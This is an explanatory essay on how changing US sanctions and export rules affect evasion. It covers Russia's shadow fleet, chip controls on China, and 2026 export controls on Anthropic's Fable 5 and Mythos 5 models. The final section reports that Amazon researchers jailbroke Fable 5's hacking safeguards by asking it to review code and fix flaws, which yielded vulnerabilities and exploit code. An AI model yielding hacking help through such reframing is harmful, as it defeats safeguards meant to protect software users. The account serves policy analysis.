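Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Uncharted*, estimated the number of dark ships. They had no list of known offenders to train a computer program on, so they used an algorithm that groups ships by similarity. They gave it the characteristics and movements of about 2,160 crude tankers a year, including suspicious gaps in transmission near ports in sanctioned countries. Between 2017 and 2023, an average of 555 tankers fell into the dark group, about a quarter of the world's crude fleet. These tankers were older than the others, belonged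 to firms with smaller fleets and sailed under more obscure flags. They carried about 9.3 million tonnes of crude a month, or 7 per cent of recorded world exports.

These totals cover Iran, Venezuela, Syria and North Korea as well as Russia, and they depend on the algorithm correctly identifying misconduct that nobody observed directly. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues checked only some of its results against satellite images. They found that dark shipments largely made up for the fall in recorded exports when sanctions tightened. In their model, Russian oil that Europe no longer bought went to China and lowered prices there, which left the world price almost unchanged.

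Counts of Russia's shadow fleet vary with what researchers include. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, puts it at more than 700 tankers. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv, found 143, but counted only those that left Russian ports loaded in February 2026. Wickenden and Levi's *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found that shadow tankers carried 66 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude in August 2026, while tankers owned or insured in G7 or allied countries carried the other 34 per cent. Russia depends much more on Western insurance for refined products such as diesel. Ships with mainstream insurance carried 71 per cent of these in April, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026).

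Western tankers' share of the Russian crude trade has risen and fallen with American policy. It dropped to 24.4 per cent in November 2025, according to S&P Global, as a grace period ended for sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies. *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption* (Lin, 2026) reports that the share had recovered to 33.2 per cent by May 2026, after the United States exempted some Russian oil from sanctions to prevent shortages during the war in the Middle East. Changeable rules evidently hadn't driven these shipowners away permanently. A tanker can take a different cargo on its next voyage, so its owner can leave and come back cheaply, like a Bitcoin miner with machines in shipping containers.

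### What the authorities could no longer see

Unlike Mir, the shadow fleet has reduced oversight by everyone. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares ships' broadcasts with satellite radar, which detects activity in port even when ships are not transmitting. After February 2022, the ratio of radar-detected activity to broadcast activity roughly doubled at Russia's western ports compared with other ports. Broadcasts fell while radar readings did not rise, which suggests that ships were still loading with their transmitters off. The study does not estimate how much oil they carried.

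Tracking helps prevent collisions as well as enforce sanctions, so losing it affects every country whose coast these ships pass. KSE Institute counted 143 loaded tankers, of which 94 per cent were more than 15 years old. A ship flies the flag of the state that registered it, and that state must hold it to safety rules. Wickenden and Levi found 45 shadow vessels flying false flags at the end of August 2026. No state takes responsibility for such a ship, and an owner hidden behind several companies is hard to sue.

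Part of the fleet has since come under firmer Russian control. The Russian flag's share of shadow tankers rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to 23 per cent a year later, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Three Russian insurers covered about 24 per cent of the fleet. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that most of the ships that changed to the Russian flag were already under sanctions. The Russian government is responsible for tankers on its register, even if Western governments distrust its inspections.

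Other tankers continue to move between small registries. In November 2026, Equatorial Guinea became the fleet's third-largest flag, according to a later edition from KSE Institute. The European Union is now targeting the people behind the ships, with its latest sanctions covering owners, managers and insurers (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*).

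### When an ally looks for the exit

Farrell and Newman think the United States has most to fear from its allies leaving, because European states control important hubs or could build their own. The International Criminal Court, in the Netherlands, is a small example. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who worked for the court, beginning with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

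That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software on about 1,800 workstations with openDesk, an open-source package from an organisation owned by the German government. The court was preparing for the possibility that Washington would extend the sanctions from individual officials to the whole institution, which would have forced American companies to stop serving it, perhaps with very little notice. Reuters had reported in September that the American government was considering this, and that the court had already paid its staff's salaries for the rest of the year.

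The court's case fits the claim about volatility best of all the cases here, because the court left a service that still worked for fear of the next rule. But it is only one organisation, and a particularly exposed one. Many European governments also wanted to depend less on American software for reasons such as privacy and cost, so others had already paid to develop an alternative that the court could use.

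The court's administrators can still identify users, keep records and close accounts on the new software, so it is not harder to govern in general. The United States lost a way to put pressure on the court, and perhaps a legal route to some of the court's data. But the court depended on more than office software. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under American sanctions, told *Le Monde* that he had lost accounts with several American companies and could hardly use bank cards, because most European cards run on Visa or Mastercard.

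An earlier European attempt to trade beyond the reach of American sanctions failed. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and threatened to restore sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected major Iranian banks despite the European Union's opposition. France, Germany and Britain then created INSTEX, a channel for trade with Iran that avoided the dollar. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The American reversal gave European governments a motive to build the channel, but companies would not risk their American business to use it.

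### Can sanctions work anyway?

Sanctions can still work when a substitute survives, because they can also make trade more expensive. Russia exported 6 per cent more crude in the fourth year of the war than before the invasion but earned less from its oil because it had to offer discounts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). In August 2026 Russia's main grade of crude sold for $22 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. PISM argues that sanctions continue to limit what the Russian government can spend in the long run.

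High world prices can hide that cost. Russia's income from fossil fuel exports reached €754 million a day in October 2026, its highest since December 2022 (Wickenden, 2026, *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). The war in the Middle East had pushed up world oil prices, so Russia could earn more even while selling at a discount. Measuring the cost would require comparing this income with what Russia would have earned at the same world prices without sanctions, which nobody can observe.

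Sanctions can also achieve their purpose before a good substitute exists. Iran's foreign minister made the lifting of sanctions, including the SWIFT ban, a central demand in the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. Control over access to SWIFT gave the United States and Europe something valuable to trade, and Iran had no comparable network to turn to. Iranian banks have since joined SPFS, so the threat of another SWIFT ban might be a little weaker.

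However, stricter sanctions can be less effective. *The Dynamics of Evasion* (Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes, 2025) models Russia's decision to build up its shadow fleet. All the sanctions it considers reduce Russia's profits over time, but a lower price cap or tighter enforcement reduces them less than a higher cap or looser enforcement, because stricter sanctions give Russia more reason to expand the fleet. This result comes from the strictness of the rules and would hold even if Western governments never changed them without warning.

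## Did changing US chip rules speed up China's move to its own chips?

The United States has twice used export rules to keep advanced hardware out of China, first with communications satellites and then with AI chips. Both times, foreign manufacturers offered replacements. The satellite rules have since eased, so that case can be studied from start to finish.

### Satellites without American parts

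In the 1990s, Chinese rockets launched American-built communications satellites. After two launches failed, the manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped Chinese engineers work out what had gone wrong, and many members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve China's missiles. An October 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export system to the State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999.

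Under ITAR, a single controlled American part made a whole foreign satellite subject to American rules. A European company that used such a part needed American permission to export the satellite, and was unlikely to get it for a launch in China. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite that was supposed to contain no such parts and advertised it as "ITAR-free". Chinese operators bought several, and Chinese rockets launched them.

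These customers had already seen a change in American policy stop a satellite delivery. Loral had built Chinasat 8 for a Chinese operator, but the US government wouldn't let Loral send it to China for launch, and it sat in storage for years until another company bought it.

American satellite manufacturers blamed ITAR for a large loss of business, though the figures are disputed. In 2012 the Aerospace Industries Association, their trade body, said that the US share of world satellite exports had fallen from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the rule took effect. Another common estimate is that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 83 to 50 per cent after 1999. Operators typically order only about 20 large communications satellites a year, so a single contract can move a country's share by five percentage points. Demand also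 slumped after the dot-com crash, and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers.

The satellite rule was strict but, once in place, fairly stable. It lasted until 2014, when the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's system but kept the ban on exports to China. Alcatel sold its ITAR-free satellites during those 15 years, so the rule's strictness probably mattered more than volatility, although the experience with Chinasat 8 probably also hurt American sellers.

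The French satellites were also less independent than their buyers thought. In 2013 the State Department found that Aeroflex, an American supplier, had wrongly classified parts used in them. Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the ITAR-free model. The United States had lost control over the finished product but could still penalize the companies that supplied its parts.

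CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* argues that since the 1980s, American officials have repeatedly underestimated other countries' ability to find substitutes. As an example, it says tighter controls on machine tools drove American manufacturers out of business. But those manufacturers were also losing customers to cheaper and better Japanese machines, so it is hard to know how much damage the controls did.

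### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips called accelerators. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its two best accelerators to China. A general rule in October covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. It also restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced chips.

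Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated almost as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the other limits, which blocked the sale of both chips to China. Exporters were due to get 30 days to adjust, but after six days the government ordered Nvidia to comply. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated far more slowly but had plenty of fast memory, so it was still useful for running models.

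In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered some model weights. In May, two days before most of the rule was to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it didn't formally repeal most of it until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

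In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were publicly questioning whether the H20 was secure and discouraging companies from buying it.

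That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing H200 applications case by case and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the country on their way to China. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

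By this stage, Beijing was imposing most of the restrictions. In August it began to let in some H200s under its own case-by-case import licences. American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The Express Tribune reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 chips waited in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

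Two days later a new American rule took effect, only four days after BIS had announced it. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) said the rule would stop them from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above that limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The public can comment for 60 days while the rule is in force.

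### What Chinese buyers did

For more than two years, the controls did not drive Chinese customers away from Nvidia. Each time the United States banned a chip, Chinese companies bought the best one that was still legal. Nvidia's sales to China and Hong Kong grew from about $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. They fell as a share of its revenue only because its sales elsewhere grew faster.

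Chinese companies also bought early. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that four large Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new restrictions, which came two months later. Chinese companies reportedly ordered another $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the April letter. American importers had similarly stocked up on Chinese goods before Congress's annual tariff votes. Fear of the next rule clearly affected when Chinese companies bought chips, but for a while it brought Nvidia more business.

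Nvidia's H20 sales collapsed in 2025, to only about $50 million worldwide in the quarter to October, even after the United States had agreed to license the chips. By the first half of 2026, Chinese suppliers had taken much of the market. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in those six months, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, according to estimates by the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip company had 7 per cent of the market, and three other Chinese firms, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon, had 12 per cent between them.

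Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Huawei's increase offset at most about half of Nvidia's decline in number of chips, and less of the decline in computing power if Huawei's chips were slower on average.

Nvidia's 34 per cent share is puzzling, since Kessler had said that hardly any H200s had reached China by July. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which are more advanced than the H200 and which the United States does not let Nvidia sell to China. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the chips were licensed. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says that Huawei already outsells Nvidia in China but admits that reliable figures are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

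Chinese chips have improved, but buyers still prefer Nvidia's for the hardest work. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could outperform Nvidia's best system of the time, which had 72 chips, but used about four times as much electricity. That August the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described a similar pattern a year later. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

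### What happens to companies under export controls

Two studies compare companies affected by export controls with similar unaffected companies. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of suppliers and customers to find American companies that sold to any of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on US export control lists. It then compares these suppliers with other American companies of similar size in the same industry.

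American suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 per cent more than otherwise expected, so they lost an average of $857 million each, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and in the next three years they did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies were better at finding replacements. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from countries other than the United States earned more. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, kept selling to them for several years until the Dutch government restricted its exports under American pressure.

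American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared they could be held liable if those customers passed the goods on to a listed company. So uncertainty about the law did push some Chinese buyers away from American products, but it did so by making sellers nervous. Encryption companies had similarly left strong encryption out of their products when they couldn't predict what officials would approve.

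Listings usually took effect about five days after the government announced them, so this study can't separate the effect of the surprise from the effect of the ban itself. An American rule of June 2007 is a better test of that. It required licences for certain civilian goods if they were going to military users in China, and BIS had published a draft eleven months earlier, in July 2006. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a public consultation. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the 18 removed ones.

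The value of the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to its earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Chinese companies that supplied them with the controlled products filed more than four times as many patents related to those products as before.

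Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, because a company can file many for minor improvements. Officials also considered each product's military use, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it when they chose the 18 categories, so the choice wasn't random. In 2006, China had launched a large programme to develop its own technology. If that programme gave more money to militarily useful products, the study would attribute some of its effect to the American rule.

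Even so, the 2007 rule is one of the few strict controls introduced slowly and in public. The increase in research began soon afterward and grew over several years. A government that gives long notice of a strict rule should therefore still expect foreign companies to develop substitutes, just as Ethereum's miners found other uses for their machines after years of warning.

### Did the controls create a rival industry?

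Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that the controls had given Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. The argument is reasonable, though Nvidia had a commercial interest in making it. Chinese chips were worse than Nvidia's and had less mature software, so few companies would have chosen them freely. Once companies couldn't buy the best American chips, they had to adapt their software for Huawei's, and each customer gave Huawei money and experience for its next design. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that something similar happened after 2007.

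The other side replies that China had decided to build its own chips long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national semiconductor fund of more than $20 billion, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for using domestic products. Huawei announced its first large AI accelerator in October 2018, before the United States restricted Huawei and too soon after the ZTE ban for the ban to have prompted the design. China's actions in 2026 also fit this explanation. The Chinese government held back the H200s that the United States was willing to sell because it wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

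Defenders of the controls also say that lost American sales are the wrong measure. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of Crosignani's co-authors, argues that the competitive position of American firms is what matters. It says controls should also block sales from other countries, because otherwise foreign suppliers help China catch up and the United States gains nothing. Long's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) favors fewer controls but provides some support for this concern. In its model of a complete break in the semiconductor trade, American firms lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Firms in mainland China gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain $62 billion.

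The controls on chipmaking equipment are the strongest evidence that American policy still limits China. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they make chips with older ones, at greater cost and with more defects. Huawei also relied for a time on chips made outside China. Gregory Allen of CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Ascend chips, for a customer that hid Huawei's involvement.

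However, official estimates of Chinese output are not very reliable. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, but according to IDC it shipped over 300,000 in the first six months. Some of those chips may have been made earlier, and IDC may count chips differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any confident statement about Huawei's capacity.

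The two sides disagree less than they seem to. American limits on Nvidia's chips increased demand for Chinese ones, while limits on chipmaking equipment made Chinese chips harder to produce. The controls can therefore enlarge China's domestic chip industry and still reduce the country's total computing power.

### What the reversals added

If the United States had banned all advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and kept the ban in place, Chinese companies would have had to turn to Huawei sooner. Exceptions and redesigned chips brought Nvidia tens of billions of dollars that might otherwise have gone to Chinese suppliers. The changing US rules may therefore have slowed China's move to its own chips, compared with a steady ban.

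Changing the rules probably sped up the move, compared with a steady policy of allowing good but not leading chips. Between October 2023 and April 2025, a Chinese company could legally buy H20s but couldn't count on being able to buy more later. After the April letter, it had a strong reason to test Ascend chips as a backup, and once it had adapted its software to them, it would have been slower to return to Nvidia. However, no study has measured how many companies adapted their software because they expected another reversal.

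Nvidia's sales in China did not recover after the United States allowed H20 sales again within about three months, or after it later offered a much better chip, the H200. Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let them have, and some would surely have gone back to Nvidia if Beijing had not intervened. So although the two failed restarts look like the clearest sign of lasting damage, they partly reflect Beijing's restrictions.

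Beijing may itself have been reacting to the reversals. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China only lesser chips, so that its developers would become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and it gave them a good argument against buying. The remark would have caused offence under a stable policy too, but the United States had cut off the H20 only three months earlier, so Beijing probably expected it to use China's dependence again.

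The reversals therefore probably strengthened a policy China already had. Their effect is hard to estimate more precisely because, over the same period, the controls became stricter, Chinese chips improved, and Beijing changed its own rules nearly as often as Washington did.

### Do buyers of Chinese chips leave American oversight?

Even licensed Nvidia chips are hard for the United States to oversee once they reach Chinese data centres. US officials can set security conditions before a sale, but they need China's cooperation to check how the chips are used afterwards, and they cannot shut the chips down remotely. Their main power is control over future supplies. A buyer that switches to Huawei escapes that control but becomes subject to Beijing's.

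The United States has tried to keep some authority over Huawei's chips as well. In May 2025 BIS announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Within days it softened this to a warning that using the chips risked a violation. A bank in Malaysia or Brazil might take the warning seriously because it does business in dollars, but a company in Shenzhen has much less reason to worry.

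More of the remaining American influence is further up the supply chain. Chinese chipmakers still need foreign machines, spare parts and advanced memory, so the United States and its allies can limit how many chips they produce, but not who uses them. The French satellite makers depended on American suppliers in a similar way. China is also trying to replace these imports, and if it succeeds, the United States will lose its influence over these chips for much longer than any single ban on Nvidia would have lasted.

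The November 2026 rule may speed up that loss. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses a data centre that needs American products and can be made to keep records of its customers. If the data centre can't get a licence to serve it, the company might rent less computing power to stay below the limit, or it might move the work to Huawei chips in China, where American officials would see almost nothing of it.

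## How did access to the most capable US AI models change in 2026?

Until 2026, American export controls on AI mainly covered the chips that train and run models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the same body of law to two models that people were already using, then withdrew the controls within three weeks.

### From 12 companies to the general public

In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and chain them into a working attack. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public, so it first gave access to 12 American technology and financial companies to let them repair their systems before hackers had anything similar. It then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations,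 many of them abroad.

Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case about two weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecoms company without any such threat. If the government's version is right, Anthropic had some warning of possible export controls, but its ordinary customers had none.

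On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that promised a more cooperative approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

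Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licensing system for AI models. That sentence limited only the order, and the Commerce Department kept its existing powers under export law, so the directive ten days later did not violate the order. But any company that had read the sentence as a promise that it would not need a licence was soon proved wrong.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials had also told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, according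 to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The framework Anthropic was supposed to follow wasn't due until 1 August.

### The cut-off

The crisis began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 by wording requests so that its safeguards failed. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Officials contacted Anthropic the next day.

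A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials, in their first call, asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details. The letter imposing export controls came later and took effect immediately. People often say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the controls, but that figure, which comes from sources close to the company, seems to describe the earlier demand. Anthropic had switched off both models by 10 p.m. Washington time.

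### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a senior White House official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

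Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The company publicly replied that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic said the technique mostly involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic suspected that no company could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

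Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence service could get anything the order withheld from a model made in China. Officials who licensed encryption in the 1990s faced the same objection about foreign availability.

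Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted access to its product restored. But more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, which also stopped defenders from using the models to find flaws in their own systems.

The government was concerned about more than one jailbreak. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. Officials had just learned that somebody could get past those safeguards, and they had to decide quickly whether a worse method might exist. They could reasonably have been worried even if Amazon's discovery was harmless. Their decision to leave comparable models from other companies alone is harder to explain. Some critics suspected a grudge, because Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over the military's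 use of its models. A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were unrelated.

### The letter and the law

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, so it needed no published draft. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the order's two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

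The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national. The regulation on military intelligence is an odd basis for such a broad letter, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans.

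The Department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. It had previously taken the opposite view of cloud software, and Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies still rely on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary program's human-readable source code counts as an export, but giving them the version that only a computer can run does not. This is so even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something close to the source code from that version.

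The Department's best answer is probably distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. A user who can copy a model's abilities this way has arguably received some of the technology. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules do not treat that possibility as an export.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The legal doubt makes the rules less predictable. The government could send a similar letter to almost any company that sells AI over the internet if its reading of the law is correct, but if it is wrong, a court could end such a control as abruptly as it began.

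### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Americans lost access too, although the order did not bar them from using the models. Under the deemed-export rule, a Canadian on a temporary visa in Chicago counts as a foreign recipient, just as a customer in Toronto does. To comply, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship or residence status, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

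Asking account holders for a passport might not have been enough either. Many companies build a model into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents can pass requests to it. Anthropic might receive a question from an American bank's account without knowing that one of the bank's engineers in India typed it.

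Anthropic could monitor Fable 5 and shut it off, but it couldn't identify users by the one characteristic the order depended on. Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties for breaking the order, so the only safe way to obey was to stop serving everyone, which made the rule much stricter in practice than as written.

### A conditional return

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to American organisations named in an annex. Tech Policy Press reports that this included the organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Fable 5 remained under the full controls. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5, probably because officials could check a short list of known users but not the general public.

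Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Users also got no assurance that access would last. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms of the 30 June letter. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter contained no criteria for that decision and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The government ended the disruption,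 but users still had to guess the chance of losing the service again, which is *p* in the earlier worked example.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reports.

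OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, though Anthropic had just lost two models. OpenAI promised a public release "in the coming weeks" and said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

For a time, the limit on GPT-5.6 was about as strict as the one on Mythos 5 after the second letter, since only organisations on an approved list could use either model. But nobody had built on GPT-5.6 yet, so restricting it disrupted no existing products. The June events therefore allow a comparison between a strict rule imposed before users depended on a model and one imposed afterwards. The comparison is rough because the customers, companies and models all differed, and OpenAI had promised that the wait would be short.

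### July to December

An administration official later told CBS News that the framework under the June executive order was final. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed on further voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

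These arrangements make officials more likely to examine a model before its public release, which should reduce the need for sudden recalls. But the framework and the September commitments are voluntary, and neither removes the legal powers Lutnick claimed in June, so a company that cooperates fully could still receive another letter.

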